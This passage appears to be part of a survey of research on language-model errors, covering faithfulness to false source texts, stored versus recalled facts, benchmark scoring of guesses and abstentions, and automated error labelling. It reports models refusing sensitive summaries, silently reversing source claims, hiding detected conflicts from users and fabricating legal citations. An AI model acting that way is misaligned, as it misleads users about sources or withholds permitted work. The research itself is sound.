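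Gemini 3 Flash both wrote the passages and graded most of the answers, and no person checked the grades. A second model agreed with 92% of the grades in a sample. All six tested models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Restating false data

Models may resist false information less when they only have to restate it. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) asked nine open models to turn short data entries about Czech and Slovak topics into sentences. Some entries were true, some had real names or dates in the wrong places, and some used invented names. The prompt told the models to use only the data and preserve every value.

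One entry dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, and Llama 4 Scout changed this to 1620, the true year. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl, on the ground that Kryl had not yet been born. These were clear but exceptional cases of memory overriding the context. On a scale from 1 to 5, faithfulness to the data averaged 4.49 with true entries and 4.44 with false ones.

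Even that small difference may not be real. Kimi K3, the LLM judge, gave higher scores than human annotators did, by 0.35 points on true entries but only 0.16 on false ones. This bias is larger than the difference between the scores. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a judge that agreed less with human annotators, the penalty for false data was 0.18 points. A study using only that judge could have reported a much stronger effect of memory.

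Failure to recognise false entries doesn't seem to fully explain why the models followed them. The two largest models were almost as faithful to entries they had classified as false (4.92) as to those they had classified as true (4.94). This fits Jeripity Venkata's finding that models almost always follow a document when told to use nothing else. The classifications were often wrong, though. When asked whether entries were true, false or fictional, the best model was right only 54% of the time, and guessing would give about 33%.

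### How training changes reliance on the text

Training that improves a model's answers can also make it less responsive to the supplied text. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, studied distillation, in which a larger model guides the training of a smaller one. They trained Qwen3-4B to answer questions about scientific papers, then edited the papers to support different answers. Training raised accuracy on the original papers from 49.0% to 52.4%. But the model also kept its old answer more often after the edit, on 35.8% of the questions it had answered correctly from the original paper, up from 20.1% before training.

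The effect was strongest where the model had favoured the original answer before training, which suggests that memory was at least partly responsible. After training on pairs of papers supporting different answers to the same question, the model reached 51.9% accuracy, and the proportion of old answers was 25.9%.

*GRACE* reports a similar problem in small models rewarded only for correct final answers. Accuracy rose at all three sizes tested, but faithfulness to the text fell in the 1.7-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models. Adding a reward for faithful steps improved both.

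### Whether to obey, correct or flag a false text

Researchers disagree about what a model should do when the context is false. Kamoi and colleagues' criterion requires a model restricted to the notice to give 1887 as the year the Eiffel Tower opened. Lai and Huang count only the true answer as correct, whatever the passage says. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model asked to report a source should preserve its claims but may add a separate disclaimer. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) argues that the model should tell the user about the conflict.

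Here is how these standards would apply to three answers about the notice:

| Answer | Kamoi and colleagues | Lai and Huang | Zahraei and colleagues | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1887." | No error | Error | Faithful | Fails to flag the conflict |
| "1889." | Context error | Correct | Error, because the change is silent | Corrects the claim but fails to flag the conflict |
| "The notice gives 1887. Separately, the tower actually opened in 1889." | Arguably a context error, because memory affects the answer | Correct, if the grader takes 1889 as the answer | Faithful | Flags and corrects the claim |

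The same answer can count as an error or a success, depending on the standard. In *FutureBench*, the checking prompt raised o4-mini's rate of false answers on earlier events from 33.9% to 87.0%, which Lai and Huang treat as a large increase in errors. But the prompt told the model to answer from the passage if it was sufficient and coherent, so the same change could count as a large improvement on a benchmark that measures faithfulness to the context.

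The case for reporting a source as written is strongest when the user wants to know what it says. In an example from Zahraei and colleagues, a model that extracts the reported symptoms from a patient's clinical notes should not alter them to fit medical knowledge. Their standard does not require a model to follow a harmful document when the user asks what to do.

To measure how often models depart from a source, they wrote 940 pairs of documents that differ only in their central claim. One version agrees with what models are likely to believe and the other contradicts it. Their main measure is

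FaithGap = rate of faithful responses to agreeable documents − rate of faithful responses to contradictory documents.

When asked for summaries, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a FaithGap of 32.3 percentage points, the largest of the 22 model versions tested. Refusals count as unfaithful, so this figure reflects them as well as silent changes to what the contradictory documents said. On documents about unsafe or socially sensitive topics, Claude refused 46.6% of the time and silently reversed the claim 1.3% of the time. One version of the open model Tulu 3 70B silently reversed 46.9% of such claims. A user can see a refusal and look elsewhere, but can't notice a silent reversal without reading the original.

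Silent reversals may also be rarer outside the laboratory. Zahraei and colleagues tested seven models on real social media posts containing health misinformation and found only two silent reversals in 4,592 responses. Models more often weakened a claim, for example by writing that the post "alleges" something it stated as fact.

Telling a model to stick to the source can make its responses less faithful. Gemma 3 12B often summarised a false claim accurately and then added a disclaimer, which the researchers count as faithful. When they told it to add no knowledge, opinion or judgement, its rate of faithful responses to one group of sensitive documents fell by 26.3 percentage points.

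Users often do not specify whether they want what a source claims or what is true. For example, a user might ask for a patient leaflet based on a document that contains a medical error. If the model repeats the error, the leaflet will pass it on to patients, but if the model corrects it without saying so, the user will not know that the document is unreliable. The model can avoid both problems by pointing out the error to the user.

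Luo and colleagues found that models often fail to mention when a document conflicts with their stored knowledge. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open models on documents that supported wrong answers in health, economics and psychology. All five models had reliably answered the questions correctly without a document. In a multiple-choice test that also included two older sets of questions, only about a third of responses mentioned the conflict. Gemini and the open models noted it more often in their reasoning than in the answer shown to the user.

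On more realistic writing tasks, models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. The models rated plausibility themselves, so their ratings may differ from an expert's. If the ratings are roughly right, models are least likely to warn users about errors that are hard to notice.

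## Errors in knowledge stored in the model

Suppose the user asks when the Eiffel Tower opened without supplying the notice, and the model still answers 1887. This is a parametric knowledge error, because the model had no text to misread. Training may never have stored the correct year, 1889, in the model's weights, or the weights may hold the year but the model could not recall it for this question. In both cases, the model guessed when it could have replied "I don't know".

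The remedy for a factual error depends on its cause. A bigger model or more training data may supply a missing fact, but if the model already stores the fact, it needs better recall. Rewarding a model for answering "I don't know" can prevent a false answer without adding any knowledge. A wrong answer such as "1887" does not show which of these remedies would help.

### How WikiProfile tests a fact

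*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tries to distinguish facts that a model lacks from facts that it stores but cannot recall. Its benchmark, WikiProfile, has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the facts, wrote the questions and used Google Search to look for other possible answers. The researchers discarded a fact if any of its questions was ambiguous. They also reviewed 237 facts on which four strong models had all failed at least one question, and removed 43.

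One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money. The Wikipedia article mentions the band first and Paterson second. A direct question gives the band and asks for the bassist, while a reverse question gives Paterson and asks for the band. The ten questions are as follows:

- Two test whether the model has stored the fact. One gives it the article's text up to the word before "Bobby Paterson" and asks it to continue. The other gives it the same passage followed by a direct question.
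- Four test whether the model can recall the fact without the passage. Two are direct and two are reverse, and each pair has one question close to Wikipedia's wording and one in everyday language.
- Four are multiple-choice versions of the recall questions.

The researchers collected eight responses to each question, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded them. A question's grade is

*g*(*q*) = *c* / (*c* + *i*),

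where *c* is the number of correct responses and *i* the number of incorrect ones. The formula leaves out partly correct answers and responses that do not attempt an answer. Three correct responses, one incorrect response and four that don't count give a grade of 3/4, or 0.75.

A model "encodes" a fact if its grade is above 0.5 on at least one of the two storage questions. It "knows" the fact if its grade is above 0.5 on all four recall questions. Calderon and colleagues test encoding without thinking, so that the model has less chance to work out the answer from other facts. They test recall both with and without thinking, which gives five possible profiles:

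| Profile | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Yes or no |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

Here are invented results for the fact about Love and Money, showing how many of the graded responses were correct:

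| Question | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | 3 of 4 | Not tested |
| Name the bassist, given the passage | 7 of 8 | Not tested |
| Name the bassist (Wikipedia's wording) | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Name the bassist (everyday wording) | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Name the band (Wikipedia's wording) | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Name the band (everyday wording) | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

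The model encodes the fact, because either of the first two grades is enough to show this. Without thinking, it fails both reverse questions, so it does not know the fact. With thinking, it passes all four recall questions, so the profile is "recall with thinking". If thinking had raised the last result only to 4 of 8, the grade would be exactly 0.5 and the profile would be "recall failure", even though the model named the bassist correctly in all 16 attempts.

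### Results for 13 models

The table gives percentages of all facts, after the researchers excluded a small number that they could not grade:

| Model | Encoded | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.5% | 66.4% | 13.0% | 18.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.2% | 73.2% | 12.6% | 11.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 65.7% | 10.3% | 19.6% |
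| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.1% | 45.0% | 19.2% | 26.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 83.8% | 41.1% | 14.6% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 82.8% | 43.5% | 20.3% | 19.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8% | 23.6% | 7.4% | 32.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9% | 10.4% | 3.6% | 28.9% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% |

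Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without thinking, the models failed to recall 26% to 34% of all facts despite having encoded them. Thinking reduced these failures to 11% to 12%. Across the models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly.

GPT-4.1 recalled more facts directly than the newer GPT-5 or GPT-5.2, although GPT-5 did best of the three with thinking enabled.

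The researchers also conclude that making a model bigger helps it store facts but does not necessarily help it recall them. In the Gemma models, recall failures rose from 13.0% of facts at the smallest size to 31.6% at the largest, but the largest model had encoded over five times as many facts, so it had more to fail to recall. Recall of encoded facts did improve with size in this family, as the share recalled directly rose from 6% in the 1B model to 24%, 37% and 47% in the larger ones.

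All these facts come from Wikipedia, and other websites often repeat its contents. The results therefore do not show that models store 95% of what appears in obscure reports or on rarely visited web pages.

### Rare facts and reverse questions

Models had more trouble recalling rare facts than storing them. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most viewed and least viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Thinking added 11.3 percentage points for popular facts and 20.1 for rare ones. In the three smallest Gemma models, the gap between popular and rare facts was not much larger in recall than in encoding, so missing knowledge accounted for more of their difficulty with rare facts.

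Reverse questions were harder than direct ones for every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded and both reverse questions for 74%. Thinking narrowed the difference from about nine percentage points to two.

This resembles the reversal curse, but Calderon and colleagues argue that the model stores the link in both directions, because reverse questions were no harder than direct ones when the model chose from four options. Reverse questions were easier for nine of the 13 models.

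The multiple-choice results have another possible explanation. If "Love and Money" is among the options, a model can recall that band's bassist and match the name to the one in the question. This requires only the link from band to bassist, which is the direction the model learned. Success on these questions therefore does not show that the model also stores a link from Paterson to the band.

### What thinking adds

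It is not obvious why thinking should help with questions like these, which need no reasoning. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations.

Most of the models trained to think gave the correct answer more consistently when they did so. This would not be expected if thinking only made the answers more varied, and so made at least one of the eight more likely to be right. The three larger Gemma models, which were only prompted to reason step by step, became less consistent.

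The researchers believe thinking mainly helps a model find facts it has encoded. Thinking recovered at least 40% of the encoded facts that models trained to think could not recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. A model might also work out the answer from related facts. Asked where Oasis played their first show, for example, it could recall that the band came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club known for new bands.

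They acknowledge that this difference does not rule out inference. A model that has not stored a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to infer the answer.

### How the pass rules affect the conclusion

A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of two questions, but counts as knowing it only if it passes all four. Calderon and colleagues chose these rules because they regard one success as enough to show that a fact is stored, but think knowledge should not depend on how someone asks the question.

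The rules make recall failures easier to find than encoding failures. Suppose all six questions are equally hard, and a model has an independent 90% chance of passing each one. Then

encoded = 1 − 0.1² = 99%, and known = 0.9⁴ ≈ 66%.

Like the strongest models in the study, this hypothetical model would appear to store nearly everything but have a serious problem with recall. Real results are correlated, since a model that can name the bassist in response to one wording can usually do so in response to another. But the example shows that a large difference between the two percentages does not prove that recall is the bottleneck.

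Counting only the direct questions gives a fairer comparison. GPT-5 recalled 65% of its encoded facts when it had to pass all four questions, but 82.9% when only the two direct ones counted. Its failures therefore fall from 35% of encoded facts to 17%. That is still well above the 4.7% of facts that it failed to encode, so the main conclusion holds for GPT-5, but the difference is much smaller.

The two storage questions also test only the direct direction. If a model has stored the link from band to bassist but not the reverse, WikiProfile records a recall failure, although part of the knowledge may be missing. This could affect many cases, because when larger models answered without thinking, they failed only the reverse questions for 40% to 50% of the facts they did not know.

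The passage of about 100 words could also make encoding look more common, because it may help a model guess an answer it has not stored. The researchers tried to prevent this by choosing facts that are hard to guess from the text.

They tested several other choices in the method:

- They tried five other pass marks in place of 0.5. Even at 0.99, the strongest models encoded nearly all the facts, and recall failures remained common.
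- They compared three ways of handling partly correct answers and non-attempts, which gave similar results.
- They had GPT-5 grade a sample of 4,160 responses, and it agreed with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 98.2%.
- They compared Wikipedia's wording with everyday wording in 104 statistical tests and found no significant differences.
- They repeated the comparison of direct and reverse questions with all facts included, whether or not the model had encoded them, and separately for each type of answer. Reverse questions were still harder.
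- They checked whether eight responses per question were enough, and found that random variation changed the overall percentages by only about half a point in either direction.

None of these checks replaces the "at least one" and "all" rules with two equally strict rules. The study is good evidence that models often fail to recall facts they can produce with a strong hint, but the exact ratio of recall failures to encoding failures depends on the rules used.

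### Why models guess

Failing to recall a fact leads to a false statement only if the model answers anyway. WikiProfile does not measure how often a model should have abstained, because its grade counts only attempted answers. A model that answered correctly once and abstained seven times would get a perfect grade of 1.

Guesses can have serious consequences. By June 2026, a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases involving citations fabricated by AI, up from about 200 a year earlier (Voss, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*). In one case, the court imposed sanctions of more than $110,000 on lawyers who had cited 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations. The rise may partly reflect wider use of AI and closer checking, so it does not show that models fabricate more often.

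Kalai and colleagues, who described DeepSeek-V3's three wrong birthdays, explain guessing in two stages. In the first stage of training, a model learns to produce text that resembles its training data. Kalai and colleagues compare this with an easier task, in which the model sees a mixture of true statements and plausible false ones and must tell them apart. They prove that, roughly,

error rate when writing statements ≥ 2 × error rate when classifying them.

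If a model cannot tell true birthdays from false ones, it will also produce false ones. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model cannot work out one it has not learned. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, we should expect a model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. Facts in Wikipedia tend to appear many times in training data, which may help explain why models encoded so many of the facts in WikiProfile.

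A model can learn to avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", but the way developers test models often discourages this. If a correct answer scores one point, and both a wrong answer and an abstention score zero, a guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*, so abstaining never scores better than guessing. Kalai and colleagues found that most of the popular benchmarks they reviewed score answers this way, so a developer who wants a high score has a reason to train a model that guesses.

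They propose telling the model how sure it must be before it answers. For a confidence threshold *t*, a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, so a model that is 60% sure should abstain. For this to work well, the model must also be able to judge how likely it is to be right.

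### How benchmarks score guesses and abstentions

Two current tests of stored knowledge count abstentions separately from wrong answers. SimpleQA Verified, from Google, has 1,000 short factual questions. AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, covers a range of academic and professional subjects. Both are closed-book, meaning the model cannot search or use documents.

Accuracy is the fraction of all questions that a model answers correctly, and the incorrect rate is the fraction it answers wrongly. AA-Omniscience's "hallucination rate" has a different denominator:

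hallucination rate = wrong answers / (all responses that are not correct).

The denominator includes wrong answers, partly correct answers and abstentions. SimpleQA Verified instead combines accuracy with the fraction of attempted questions that the model gets right. Its F1 score is

F1 = 2 × correct answers / (all questions + attempted questions).

Here is how three imaginary models would score on 100 questions:

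| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| Wrong | 40 | 10 | 8 |
| Abstained | 10 | 50 | 2 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 40% | 90% |
| Incorrect rate | 40% | 10% | 8% |
| Hallucination rate | 80% | 17% | 80% |
| Correct minus wrong | 10 | 30 | 82 |
| F1 | 52.6% | 53.3% | 90.9% |

Model A ranks above Model B on accuracy but below it on every other measure, because it guesses more. Model C has the same hallucination rate as Model A but gives only a fifth as many wrong answers, fewer even than Model B, whose hallucination rate is much lower. The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, so it does not measure how often a user will receive a false answer.

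F1 penalises guessing only weakly. A guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F1, so even guesses that are only 27% likely to be right would raise Model B's expected score. If the score were instead the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones, the threshold would be 50%.

*Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article on the release of Claude Fable 5, reports that the model ranked first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience but 15th on the measure that rewards avoiding wrong answers. It still ranked first on the index that combines the two.

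*Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a blog post from June, gives hallucination rates of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Fable 5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% for GLM-5.2. It concludes that GPT-5.5 hallucinates three times as much as GLM-5.2. But these rates are shares of the questions each model did not answer correctly, so GPT-5.5 would give three times as many false answers only if both models answered the same number of questions correctly. If GPT-5.5 got 60% right and GLM-5.2 got 30%, for example, they would give wrong answers to about 34% and 20% of all questions.

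In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience. The company removed questions that were public or had become too easy, added new ones and corrected faulty ones, so the June figures are not comparable with later results. Accuracy on this test now counts for 10% of the company's overall index of model ability, and avoiding hallucination counts for 5%.

Under this weighting, whether a guess helps depends partly on how many questions the model already answers correctly. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and abstains on the rest. One more correct answer adds a percentage point of accuracy, which raises the index by 0.1 points. One wrong answer raises the hallucination rate from zero to 1/50, or 2%, which lowers the index by 0.1 points. A first guess therefore helps on average only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. If the model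 answers only ten questions correctly, a wrong answer lowers the index by less, and a first guess helps on average if it has at least a 36% chance of being right.

### Recent results from developers and testers

Anthropic's tests show that a model can know more than an older one and still give many false answers. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes three factual benchmarks that the company ran without web search or other tools. Mythos Preview answered 60.1% of Anthropic's internal set of hard questions correctly and was unsure on 12.9%, which leaves 27.0% wrong. The older Claude Opus 4.6 answered 41% correctly. Mythos Preview got 70.2% right on SimpleQA Verified and 70.8% on the earlier version of AA-Omniscience.

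Anthropic's main measure was the number of correct answers minus wrong ones, which gives Mythos Preview a score of 33.1 on the internal questions. Anthropic announced newer models in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so all these figures describe earlier ones.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 4.2% on AA-Omniscience v1.1 in November 2026, before its release. Voss reports that this was the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. The rate covers only the questions that a model did not answer correctly, which for Gemini 4 Carbon were at most 55% of the total, so it gave wrong answers to at most 4.2% × 55%, or about 2.3%, of all the questions. On nearly all the questions that it did not answer correctly, it abstained or gave a partly correct answer. A comparison with the rates from June suggests that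 developers can greatly reduce guessing, although the size of the improvement is uncertain because the questions changed.

OpenAI also reports an internal hallucination benchmark in its system card for GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the card gives "barely any details about the evaluation" and omits the number of test items. Without that number, a reader cannot tell whether a small improvement is real. If a model answered 10% of the questions incorrectly, the 95% margin of error would be about six percentage points with 100 questions and about 0.6 with 10,000.

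## Assigning a failure to a cause

The same wrong answer can have several causes. Suppose a user asks for the area of a circular pond with a radius of 3 metres. The correct answer is π × 3² = 9π, or about 28.3 square metres, but the model replies "6π". It could have got there in three ways:

- It misread the question and worked out the distance around the pond, which is 2π × 3 = 6π.
- It forgot the formula and took the area of a circle to be 2πr.
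- It used the right formula but made a slip in the arithmetic, taking 3² to be 6.

Under the four-way division, answering the wrong question is most naturally an instruction-following failure. The false formula is a parametric knowledge error, and the arithmetic slip is a reasoning error. The remedies are, respectively, a clearer question, a formula sheet and a calculator, but we can't tell which is needed from the reply "6π" alone, because all three errors could produce it.

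The model's working helps identify the cause. "π × 3² = 6π" points to a slip, while "2π × 3 = 6π" rules out a slip but leaves the other two causes open. Even full working may not match the process that produced the answer, so any label is an inference from the text.

*Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023) describes an early attempt to infer the causes of failures systematically. The researchers read GPT-4's solutions to 100 problems and checked whether the model had recalled the concepts it needed, turned them into the right equations, and done the algebra and arithmetic correctly. Of the 80 flawed solutions, 34 failed on the concepts, 15 on the equations and 30 on the calculations. In the remaining one, GPT-4 had misunderstood the problem.

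### How ErrorMap labels a failure

Reading solutions by hand is too slow for thousands of failures. Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, had a language model do the work. Their method, ErrorMap, does not start with a fixed list of causes:

1. An analyst model receives a question and a wrong response. It also gets the reference answer, if there is one, and up to three correct responses from other models.
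2. The analyst lists what a correct solution needs. For each item, it notes whether the wrong response includes it and how well, and quotes the evidence.
3. It picks out the first major error that led to the wrong answer, and gives it a short title in its own words.
4. A model groups the titles into at most 25 categories. It starts with one batch of titles, revises the categories as it sees more, and then reviews the final list.
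5. The model goes back through the titles and assigns each one to a single category.
6. The last two steps can be repeated within a category to create subcategories.

One problem was to find all positive whole numbers a, b and c that satisfy a³ + b³ + c³ = 2001. The solutions are the three orderings of 10, 10 and 1. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite found all three but gave only one as its final answer, and the analyst titled the error "Incomplete solution set".

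The analyst also noticed that Gemini had stopped its search early, without trying 9 as the largest number. This mistake came before the omission but did no harm, because 9 leads to no solutions. Choosing the "first major error" therefore requires judging which mistakes mattered.

### ErrorAtlas and the four kinds of error

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues applied ErrorMap to 83 models and 35 datasets, which covered general knowledge, mathematics, medicine, tables, code and calls to other software. They sampled about 10% of each model's failures on each dataset, 7,049 in total, and used the open model gpt-oss-120b to analyze them. The result is ErrorAtlas, a fixed list of 17 categories that other researchers can reuse.

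The table shows how these categories correspond to the four kinds of error, with each category's share of the failures:

| Kind of error | ErrorAtlas categories | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error | Logical reasoning (9.1%), computation (8.5%), incomplete reasoning (5.0%), counting (4.7%), unit conversion (1.8%) | 29.0% |
| Instruction-following failure | Missing required element (15.6%), output formatting (7.7%), irrelevant content (7.1%) | 30.3% |
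| Parametric knowledge error | Factual error (5.7%) | 5.7% |
| Context error | No separate category | – |
| Could be more than one kind | Specification misinterpretation (11.5%), incorrect identification (9.0%), answer selection (4.4%), naming or symbol error (3.2%), false positive detection (1.0%), error detection failure (0.7%) | 29.8% |
| No clear place | Tool use (2.8%), inappropriate refusal (1.4%) | 4.2% |

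The remaining 1% are failures that the model put under "Other" or "Hard to Analyze".

Context errors have no category of their own and fall under several others. For example, "specification misinterpretation" includes both misunderstanding a task and misreading the supplied text. In one case, DeepSeek-V3 read a speech in which Stalin said that Russia's backwardness had led to repeated beatings by foreign powers. Asked which later Soviet decision the speech best supported, the model chose the launch of Sputnik over the creation of the Warsaw Pact. The analyst blamed a misreading of the passage, but the model could have understood it and drawn a poor inference.

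Tool errors are hard to classify because the same wrong action can have different causes. A model might call the wrong program because it misread the program's description, ignored an instruction or planned badly. An unjustified refusal is also hard to classify, since it contains no false statement or faulty step. A strict reader could call it an instruction-following failure because the model didn't do what the user asked, but that label would obscure that the model never attempted the task.

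### Omissions and the 44% figure

Omitting a required element was the most common failure, making up 15.6% of the total. It occurred in 31 of the 35 datasets and 82 of the 83 models. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found little discussion of it in earlier research, except in work on retrieving information.

Some of these omissions are questionable. One user asked, "what does tasmar contain". GPT-4o replied that Tasmar is a brand name for tolcapone, a drug for Parkinson's disease, and described its use and risks. The reference answer also lists 13 inactive ingredients, so the analyst recorded an "Omission of Required Ingredient List". The user had not explicitly asked for inactive ingredients, so this is not clearly an instruction-following failure under Kamoi and colleagues' definition. GPT-4o might also have omitted them because it lacked that knowledge. ErrorMap may be especially likely to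 find omissions because the analyst begins by listing everything a correct response should include.

The second main finding concerns MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Omni-MATH, three benchmarks known for demanding reasoning. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report that about 44% of the errors on them had little to do with reasoning. The paper does not spell out the calculation, but the figure matches what is left after removing four categories, namely logical reasoning, incorrect identification, specification misinterpretation and incomplete reasoning:

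1 − (947 + 317 + 173 + 91) / 2,744 ≈ 44%.

Computation errors make up half of that 44%, or 22% of all errors on the three benchmarks. The four-way division treats miscalculations as reasoning errors, which lowers the figure to 22%. It also treats counting errors and faulty unit conversions as reasoning errors, which lowers it further to about 15%. The finding therefore does not show that nearly half the failures on these tests have causes other than reasoning in this wider sense. It is still useful to developers, because a calculator can prevent many miscalculations without improving a model's logic.

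These shares come from an older generation of models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. They also depend on the choice of datasets, 14 of which test models' calls to other software.

### A comparison with experts' labels

MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test covering many academic and professional subjects. For the original paper, *MMLU-Pro* (2024), experts examined 120 of GPT-4o's wrong answers by hand and judged the cause of each. ErrorMap produced five categories of error when Ashury-Tahan and colleagues ran it on the same test. They describe its results for GPT-4o as similar to the experts' findings.

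The table compares them, using percentages for ErrorMap from OwnYourAI's summary of *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*. Two of ErrorMap's categories correspond to one of the experts' categories. Presumably, factual errors and incomplete answers both correspond to a lack of knowledge.

| Experts | Share | ErrorMap | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error | 39% | Logical reasoning error | 44% |
| Calculation error | 12% | Mathematical mistake | 24% |
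| Lack of specific knowledge | 35% | Factual error; incomplete answer | 12%; 13% |
| Misunderstood question | 4% | Prompt misinterpretation | 5% |
| Other | 10% | No such category | – |

If these percentages are right, the two methods agree well on reasoning errors and misunderstood questions, but ErrorMap found twice the experts' share of mathematical mistakes and a smaller share of knowledge errors. The experts' figure for calculation errors is based on 120 answers and has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference in mathematical mistakes.

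This might be because the experts and ErrorAtlas treat wrong formulas differently. The experts recorded a calculation error when GPT-4o had the right formula but computed the wrong value, and gave "incorrect financial calculations" as an example of missing knowledge. ErrorAtlas has a subcategory of computation errors for using the wrong formula. If a model took the pond's area to be 2πr, the experts would say it lacked knowledge, but its answer could be classed as a computation error in ErrorAtlas.

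The experts' "other" group includes problems that GPT-4o did not cause. In 2% of cases the benchmark's own question or answer was faulty, and in 1% the software failed to extract the model's answer correctly. Without a category for such cases, annotators would have to attribute them to the model.

The methods could produce similar overall shares and still disagree about individual answers. If ErrorMap labeled ten slips as knowledge errors and ten knowledge errors as slips, its totals would not change.

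### How reliable the labels are

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report that ErrorAtlas covers 95.2% of the failures, which leaves about 340 that did not fit a useful category. High coverage is easy to achieve with broad categories such as "Incorrect identification", which includes mislabelling any object, concept, attribute or entity. A failure also counts as covered even if it is assigned to the wrong category.

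To test the accuracy of ErrorMap's labels, another model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, chose between the label ErrorMap had assigned to a failure and one drawn at random from the rest of the list. It preferred the assigned label 92% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so a judge could score 92% by recognising the better label in 84% of cases and guessing in the others.

The test is easier than it sounds, because a random alternative is usually far from the truth. For the pond, the judge might have to choose between "computation error" and "inappropriate refusal", when the real difficulty is choosing between "computation error" and "factual error". Suppose ErrorMap always assigned the second-best of the 17 labels. The judge would reject it only when the random alternative happened to be the best one, which is one time in 16. ErrorMap would then score

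15/16 ≈ 94%

without a single label being the best available.

Other checks tested the analyst's diagnosis before any grouping into categories. The judge, shown each full analysis and asked to accept or reject it, accepted 89% of those for ErrorAtlas. But rewording the analyst's instructions often changed the diagnosis. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compared 100 pairs of titles by hand and found that 25 pairs named different errors, 30 differed in how specific they were, and 45 shared the same basic idea.

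The list of categories was more stable than the individual diagnoses. With a reworded prompt and a larger sample of failures, 88% of the original categories reappeared. A smaller model with half the original sample recovered only 52% of them, including eight of the ten most common.

Some mistakes have no single correct label, so changing labels do not always mean that the analyst is careless. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues cite a model's claim that mRNA carries amino acids to the ribosome, when in fact tRNA does. This could be labelled as a false fact or as a confusion between two molecules. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, propose a way to estimate how much disagreement comes from such ambiguity. They give the labelling task to human annotators who had no part in setting the correct labels. If these annotators depart from the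 correct labels about as often as the model does, much of the disagreement probably comes from the task itself. They designed the method for ratings on an ordered scale, so it would need some adapting for categories of error.

### Supplying the knowledge to see if the answer changes

A more direct way to test a suspected cause is to remove it. If a model gets the pond's area right after someone supplies the formula, it becomes more likely that the missing formula caused the original error.

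*KLEAR* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) combined this approach with labelling. They collected 5,808 wrong responses by three Korean models to multiple-choice questions on Korean culture, language and professional subjects. GPT-5.4 read the model's reasoning for each response and chose from 13 types of failure. Knowledge failures include recalling a fact incorrectly. In an application failure, the model has the relevant knowledge but misapplies it, for example by overlooking an exception. Going by each response's main label, 59% were knowledge failures and 30% were application failures.

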